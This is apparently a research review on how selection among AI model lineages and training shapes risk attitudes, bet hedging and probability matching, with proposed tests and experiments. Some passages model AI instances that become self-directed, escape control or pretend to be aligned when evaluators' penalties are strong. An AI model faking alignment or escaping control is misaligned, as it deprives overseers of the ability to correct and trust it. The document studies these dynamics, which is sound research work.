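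Both sides agree about AI systems that "go feral", meaning they copy themselves and compete for resources without human supervision. Such systems would also come closest to the conditions for hedging, because shared failures could destroy many copies and nobody would average their scores or restore the losers from a backup. But Boudry and Friederich point out that intelligent systems might plan their own successors, in which case even this process would not be blind.

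### Lineages that depend on people

Lo and Zhao study an intermediate case in which AI lineages compete but need people to recover from disasters. In each round, an instance either uses a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to people, which they call aligned, or spends everything on its own replication, which they call self-directed. With probability p, a shock such as a failure of shared weights or hardware hits the whole lineage.

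In the simplest version, only people can restore instances after a shock, and they restore exactly those that were aligned. If a share f of the lineage is aligned, its growth rate is, apart from a constant,

p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − cf).

The lineage grows fastest when the fraction of its instances that are aligned, f, equals p/c, where p is the chance of a shock and c is the share of an instance's resources that the service uses. With p at 5 percent and c at 10 percent, that fraction is one half. A fully self-directed lineage grows faster in normal rounds but dies in the first shock.

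In the full model, people sometimes restore the wrong instances, and a lineage can restore some of its own instances. The table shows results from the full model's formula for the same p and c. Accuracy is the chance that people restore an aligned instance, and they restore a self-directed one with the remaining probability. Self-repair is the lineage's capacity to restore its own instances, as a percentage of the capacity people provide to each instance they help.

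| Accuracy of human help | Self-repair | Best aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 95% | 0% | 45% |
| 95% | 20% | 24% |
| 74% or less | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 53% or more | 0% |

Customers can also reward aligned instances in normal rounds. If this reward, adjusted for people's mistakes, covers the cost of the service, every instance should be aligned, with or without shared disasters. Partial alignment therefore arises only when the reward falls short of that cost and occasional shared disasters make up the difference.

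Copies can produce such a mixture without violating expected utility. Unlike in the 80/20 case, one action is safer than the other, so utility maximisers with different attitudes to risk could split the same way, as in Heller and Nehama's model. Suppose an aligned instance leaves 1 copy in a shock and 1.8 otherwise, while a self-directed one leaves 0 in a shock and 2 otherwise. With the utility functions from that model, agents with a risk-aversion coefficient below about 0.6 would choose self-direction and the others would choose alignment. Identical copies would need some lasting difference between them to split this way.

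The mixture also requires instances to choose independently. Lo and Zhao show that if all instances of a type took the same action in each round, the growth rate would be f times the expected logarithm for one action plus (1 − f) times that for the other. This rate is linear in f, so always taking one action would be best unless the two tied. Copies of one language model facing the same prompt may well act alike, which would remove the advantage of mixing even though their luck is fully shared.

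Several pressures can remove the incentive to help people altogether:

- A lineage can invest in repairing itself, and once this gives more protection than alignment for the same resources, selection switches to self-repair.
- A growing AI population can spread a fixed amount of human help too thinly.
- People who check which systems deserve help bear the cost of checking, while others share the benefit, so too few people may do it.

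Penalties also have limits. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, alignment reduces growth by 10 percent, pretending to be aligned by 15 percent, and escaping control by 20 percent, and the evaluators are wrong 10 percent of the time. A penalty that removes between about 12 and 56 percent of an instance's offspring favours real compliance. A weaker penalty leaves self-direction ahead, and a stronger one favours pretence, because compliant instances are still sometimes penalised by mistake.

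Once controls end, behaviour that no longer brings an advantage begins to disappear. If people don't favour aligned instances and alignment puts them at a 5 percent disadvantage each round, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8 percent of its initial value after 50 rounds. The population takes much longer to reach the best mixture. In three simulated cases, the median times to come within 5 percentage points of it ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations. Even with a new generation every three months, 600 generations would take 150 years.

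### What market data can show

A model can gain market share because it is better, cheaper or already installed in a popular product. If a model that always takes the likelier action gained share, selection for expected return could explain the gain, but so could a price cut. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how customers responded to particular behaviours while price and quality stayed the same.

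Rankings of trading agents based on short contests often reward excessive risk. With Kelly's coin, an agent that stakes 40 percent of its wealth has a slightly negative growth rate, but in 38 percent of ten-round contests it finishes ahead of an agent that stakes 20 percent. In 100-round contests, it finishes ahead only 13 percent of the time. If 1,000 agents stake everything on separate coins, about six will have multiplied their money by 1,024 after ten rounds and will lead the ranking. A developer who copied their policy would have an agent that soon goes bankrupt.

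How much risk deployed copies share remains the largest unknown. Lo and Zhao write that the parameters that determine it are hard to estimate, and they present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. In the closest available evidence, Hossain and colleagues and Kim and colleagues measured correlated errors in models' answers, but not whether customers leave or platforms remove the copies.

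Records of customer retention could provide a better estimate. Suppose 80 percent of a model's 10,000 customers stay in an average month. If their decisions were independent, the monthly retention rate would have a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. A standard deviation ten times as large, 4 points, would imply a correlation of only about 0.01 between customers, so a small amount of shared luck can cause large swings in the total.

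Even with a precise correlation, the researcher could not tell whether hedging is advantageous. The ratio test also requires the number of customers each behaviour kept in good and bad months.

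## Testing a trained system for the predicted behaviour

A developer can test a trained system by offering it gambles and counting how often it chooses each action. The theory predicts that the system might mix two actions even though one wins more often, and that it might treat the same odds differently when its copies all face the same random outcome. Customer records can't show whether shared outcomes have changed a model's behaviour.

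### The same odds with different draws

Suppose a tester tells a language model that 1,000 copies of it are answering the same question. Each copy chooses between two actions, and the first has an 80 percent chance of earning the reward. In one version of the question, a single random draw determines the result for all copies, while in the other, each copy has its own draw. The tester asks each version several hundred times and records how often the model takes the first action.

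An expected-return maximiser always takes the first action, whether the draw is shared or the draws are separate, and so does any expected-utility maximiser that values only its own reward. A system that follows the growth-maximising rule always takes the first action when the draws are separate, but only about 80 percent of the time when the draw is shared.

Robson's two lotteries are a simpler test because the tester doesn't have to estimate a proportion. The shared toss for 9 or 1 dominates the private toss for 8.5 or 1. If a system consistently picks the private toss, no amount of caution about its own return can explain the choice.

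Identical answers to the two versions don't rule out selection under shared luck. If the system's lineage only met shared draws, a policy that always mixes would have grown as fast as one that mixes only when draws are shared. The system might then choose the first action 80 percent of the time in both versions. Different answers can also mislead, because a language model may have read about bet hedging and may decide to mix its actions when a prompt mentions copies. The tester could reduce this risk by leaving the draws unexplained and letting the model learn about them from feedback, for example that a blue label marks the rounds in which all copies succeed or fail together.

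Concern for other copies can produce the same pattern. *Risk-Averse AIs* discusses instances of a model that value money going to other instances as much as their own. Suppose 100 such instances have the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the group's total in dollars, and each can take a sure $4 or toss a coin for $10 or nothing. With separate coins, each toss is worth $4.88 to them, so they gamble. With one shared coin, the group gets $1,000 or nothing, which is worth only $69 to them, so they take the sure $400. Their choices violate expected utility over each instance's own returns but satisfy it over the group's total. If the tester cancels the other copies' winnings but keeps the coin shared, the instances should choose as they do with separate coins.

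### Matching and the preference for a mixture

A test for probability matching needs only one copy of the system. The tester should tell the system the odds and that each round is independent. Otherwise the system may switch actions to learn the odds or to follow an apparent pattern.

Even a clear 80/20 split between two actions may be noise, as it mostly was in Adeney's experiment with human participants. The tester can adapt that experiment by letting the system set the odds of a device that picks between the actions at random, then offering it a choice between the device and each action alone. A system that strictly prefers its mixture will choose the device nearly every time, whichever option comes first in the prompt, while a system with noisy answers will often choose the better action. No utility function over reward can explain a steady preference for a device that wins 68 percent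 of the time over an action that wins 80 percent.

Some violations, such as ranking gambles by their median, involve no mixing. To find these, the tester has to add the same chance of a third outcome to both gambles and check whether their ranking changes.

### Other causes of an 80/20 split

A penalty for moving away from a reference policy can produce exactly the same choice frequencies as matching. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference policy's odds of taking the better action by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in average reward and β, the weight of the penalty, is 1/γ in the earlier formula. Suppose the reference policy takes each action half the time, the average rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, and β is 0.433. The odds are then e^(0.6/0.433), or 4 to 1, so the policy takes the better action 80 percent of the time. To tell this apart from matching, the developer can retrain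 the system with every reward doubled and the same penalty. The odds rise to e^(1.2/0.433), or 16 to 1, and the policy takes the better action 94 percent of the time. A matching policy stays at 80 percent, because the frequencies of reward haven't changed.

Changing the frequencies instead would be a much weaker test, as the table shows.

| Change before retraining | Penalised policy | Matching policy |
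|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Rewards doubled | 94% | 80% |
| Odds of reward changed to 60/40 | 61% | 60% |
| Odds of reward changed to 90/10 | 86% | 90% |

With 200 choices from each model, the gap between 80 and 94 percent is more than four standard errors. The developer should still repeat the retraining with several random seeds, since separate runs can produce different policies. If the training program divides the rewards by a group's standard deviation before it applies the penalty, doubling the rewards has no effect, because the standard deviation doubles too. The developer can then run the same test by halving the penalty weight instead.

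An *entropy bonus*, which rewards a policy for being random, produces the same mixture. With a uniform reference policy, the penalty equals a constant minus the policy's entropy, so a bonus of the same weight has the same optimum, and the same test detects the mixture.

Changing the sampling temperature after training changes the mixture. A temperature of T raises the odds between two actions to the power 1/T, so a model that takes the better action 94 percent of the time at temperature 1 (odds of 16 to 1) takes it 80 percent of the time at temperature 2 (odds of 4 to 1). The tester should therefore use the same temperature as in training or selection. A temperature of zero would remove any mixture, including one that selection had favoured.

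Doubling the rewards cannot identify every cause. People often match probabilities in guessing games, and a language model trained on human writing may copy the habit. If so, the matching should be present before reinforcement learning begins. The puzzle-solving models of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues first learned matching from a scripted player, then moved away from it during reinforcement learning. Comparing saved versions of the model from before and after each training stage would show when the mixture appeared.

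The developer also needs to know how the system was trained, because matching can arise without any selection among copies. Networks that learn to predict the rewarded action end up matching this way, and models trained on groups of answers can too. In pass@k training, the proportions change with the number of answers per group, so the developer can vary that number too.

A system may randomise because it lacks the memory to tell two situations apart. If so, it should stop randomising when the tester labels the situations or supplies the missing record. If the system cannot use that information, the tester has to compare its score with that of the best policy that has the same limited memory.

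### What studies of language models have measured

Most studies of language models' choices have tested for consistency or caution, which bear on expected utility only indirectly. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and presented each pair in both orders. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

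Expected utility requires more than the absence of cycles. An agent that ranks gambles by their median has no cyclic preferences but still violates independence. Mazeika and colleagues also treat variation in a model's answers as noise, by giving each outcome a utility that varies randomly around an average. If a model picks one outcome over another 80 percent of the time, they estimate that its average utility is higher by 0.84 standard deviations of the difference between the two utilities. A deliberate 80/20 mixture would produce the same estimate, so a good fit can't rule out a preference for mixing.

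*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured caution more directly. Models chose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, with 50 repetitions for each amount. A model's *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount at which it switches away from the gamble. Among OpenAI's full-size models, this rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Because the offers were in whole tokens, a value near 9.5 means the model switched between 9 and 10, as a risk-neutral agent would if it took the sure amount in a tie.

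Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly answer such questions by calculating expected value. As evidence, they found that older models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the offers together or wrote out their reasoning first. A model that treats a gamble as an arithmetic problem may behave differently when a risk arises during a long task.

In another experiment, the models became more cautious as the stakes rose. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average, with equal chance. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the average was $10, but valued the gamble at about 8 percent less than its average when that was $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5's discount rose from about 10 to 24 percent over the same range. An agent with logarithmic utility would apply a 13 percent discount at every scale. Maximizing expected return would not make an agent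 more cautious at higher stakes, but maximizing expected utility could, given a suitably curved utility function.

Some models' choices also depended on who would receive the tokens. Kimi K3 accepted a sure amount 1.82 tokens lower when choosing for a person than for itself, and Claude Opus 5 accepted 1.10 tokens less. GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models showed no such difference. A test that compares shared with separate draws therefore has to name the same recipient in both versions.

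All these gambles had even odds, so they can't show whether a model gives too much weight to rare events. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that language models may weight probabilities as prospect theory describes, which can lead a model to strictly prefer a mixture. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict how it acts as an agent.

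The trend across GPT models can't show what reinforcement learning does, because successive generations differ in size and data as well as in training. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, come closer to comparing models before and after training. They studied 50 language models and found that tuning models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10 percent increase in a model's ethics score lowered its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 percent. However, this kind of tuning need not involve reinforcement learning, and a model can become more risk-averse without violating expected utility.

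### Training caution on purpose

Developers could also give a model a particular attitude to risk and test how well it lasts. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests several ways to train a model towards its target utility function, 1 − e^(−αw):

- Developers could describe the desired caution in the document that sets out how a model should behave, or in synthetic texts about AI systems, and train on those texts.
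- They could reward cautious answers to hypothetical questions, or adjust the model's internal activations while it runs.
- In *Resource Lottery Training*, they would offer real gambles, reinforce the choices that fit the target, run the chosen gamble and let the model spend its winnings, subject to safety checks.
- In *Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, they would keep an ordinary training task and pay the model according to its return.

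With α = 0.01, the target function ranks a sure $40 above an even chance of $100 or nothing, because the gamble scores the same as a sure payment of about $38. If all the amounts are divided by ten, the function ranks the gamble above the sure $4, because the gamble now scores the same as a sure $4.88. A trainer who rewarded the safe option every time would therefore teach a different rule from the target function.

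The payment method shows why a tester must specify which outcome a utility function applies to. The aim is for expected utility over money to rise in a straight line with expected return. If returns lie between 0 and 1, one payment rule that achieves this with α = 0.01 is

payment in dollars = −100 log(1 − R/2),

where R is the return. A sure return of 0.5 then earns about $29. An even chance of 0 or 1 has the same expected return and earns either nothing or about $69, for an average of about $35. An expected-return maximiser is indifferent between them, although the gamble pays more on average. Measured in money, the agent looks risk-averse. Measured in return, it is risk-neutral, and it satisfies expected utility either way.

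*Risk-Averse AIs* also calls for a benchmark of risk aversion. It recommends training only on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000, to see whether risk aversion carries over to larger stakes. The target function makes scoring easier because the choices it implies don't depend on how much money the model already has, or on whether the model counts other instances' money as its own, as long as that money is independent of the gamble. If one random draw decides the gamble for several copies, their winnings aren't independent, so the benchmark would have to state how the copies' results are related.

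There is some early evidence on whether the training works. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to choose cautiously at low stakes, then tested it at astronomically high ones. *Risk-Averse AIs*, by some of the same researchers, reports that the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training a model's general character could also make it cautious in unfamiliar settings, and that the amount of training text mattered far more than any other factor examined. The models in that study had 9 to 31 billion parameters and came from only two families, and the paper leaves open whether the models' preferences are coherent enough to rely on.

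The caution that Mikaelson and colleagues measured in untreated models is mild by these standards. An agent with α = 0.01 would value their $10 million gamble at barely more than its $5 million minimum, a discount of 50 percent.

### The experiment that Brennan, Lo and Zhao propose

Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment with an open-weight language model that performs tasks in which an assigned goal conflicts with a rule of conduct. The model would train in two environments, in either order and for varying lengths of time. In one, human judgments determine which action earns the reward. In the other, a sandbox, completing the task always earns the reward.

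The researchers would compare the same training targets and use of replay as in their small-network experiment. They would then raise the task's value beyond its training range and measure how often the model breaks the rule. They would also measure how quickly the sandbox undoes what human feedback taught, and how much feedback would reverse this.

The theory gives figures to compare with a trained system's behaviour. After 100 rounds that rewarded obeying the rule, the idealised learner needs about 100 contrary rounds before it favours breaking the rule. But it first breaks the rule after a median of only about √(2 × 100 × log 2), or 12, contrary rounds. Brennan and colleagues don't assume that language models will match these figures. They would also test whether a stronger penalty for departing from the human-trained policy makes the model more resistant to the sandbox.

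The draft of 20 November 2026 reports no results from this experiment and states that it remains open whether real language models match probabilities. As designed, the experiment could detect matching, but it couldn't show that shared luck caused it, because it doesn't compare shared with separate draws. Adding that comparison to the reinforcement learning runs would reveal little, since a linear update has the same average whether draws are shared or separate. To test whether shared luck is the cause, the experiment would also need a stage in which whole policies multiply or disappear.

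Researchers could add this stage by training three versions of the model that take the first action 80, 90 and 100 percent of the time, and running several thousand independently sampled copies of each. In every round, each copy chooses between two actions, and the first is right with 80 percent probability. The researchers remove the copies that chose wrongly and refill the population in proportion to each version's survivors. In some trials, a single draw per round determines the right action for all copies, and in the others, each copy has a separate draw.

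With separate draws, the 100 percent version should outnumber the 80 percent version by about 26 to 1 after 20 rounds. With shared draws, the 100 percent version should disappear in the first bad round, and the 80 percent version should typically outnumber the 90 percent version by about 85 to 1 after 100 rounds. The 90 percent version would be ahead in about 8 percent of trials, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment many times.

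To test whether selection can produce a system that distinguishes the two kinds of draw, the researchers could mix both kinds in one trial, label each draw by kind, and add a version that splits 80/20 only when the label indicates a shared draw. That version should grow fastest. In further trials, they could keep half of the copies that chose wrongly. The theory predicts that the 100 percent version would then do better even with shared draws, so if the 80 percent version still won, hedging could not be the explanation.
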